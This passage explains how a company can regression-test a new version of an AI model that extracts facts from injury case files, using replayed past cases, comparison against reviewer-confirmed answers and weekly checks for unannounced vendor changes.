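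A company that has kept its audit trail can test a new version of the model on past injury cases. It runs the original documents from, say, 200 cases through the new version and compares the model's answers on treatment, days away from work, work restrictions and cause with the answers reviewers confirmed. The set should include every case in which an earlier version made a material error. It should also include some files with missing documents, to check that the model still leaves a field blank when the file doesn't contain the answer.

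The decision to switch should depend on which cases the new version gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose the old version got six of the 200 cases wrong and the new one gets five wrong. If the new version omits a work restriction in four of those five, and the old version got those four right, the new version has a fault that reviewers have not learned to look for. The company should fix the prompt or warn the reviewers before it switches, and include a few missing restrictions among the next month's seeds.

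Vendors sometimes change a model without telling anyone. Running the same ten old cases every Monday gives some warning. The wording will vary from week to week even if nothing has changed, so the software should compare only the extracted facts. If the model has found the packer's staples every week since March and then leaves them out, somebody should run the case again and then call the vendor.
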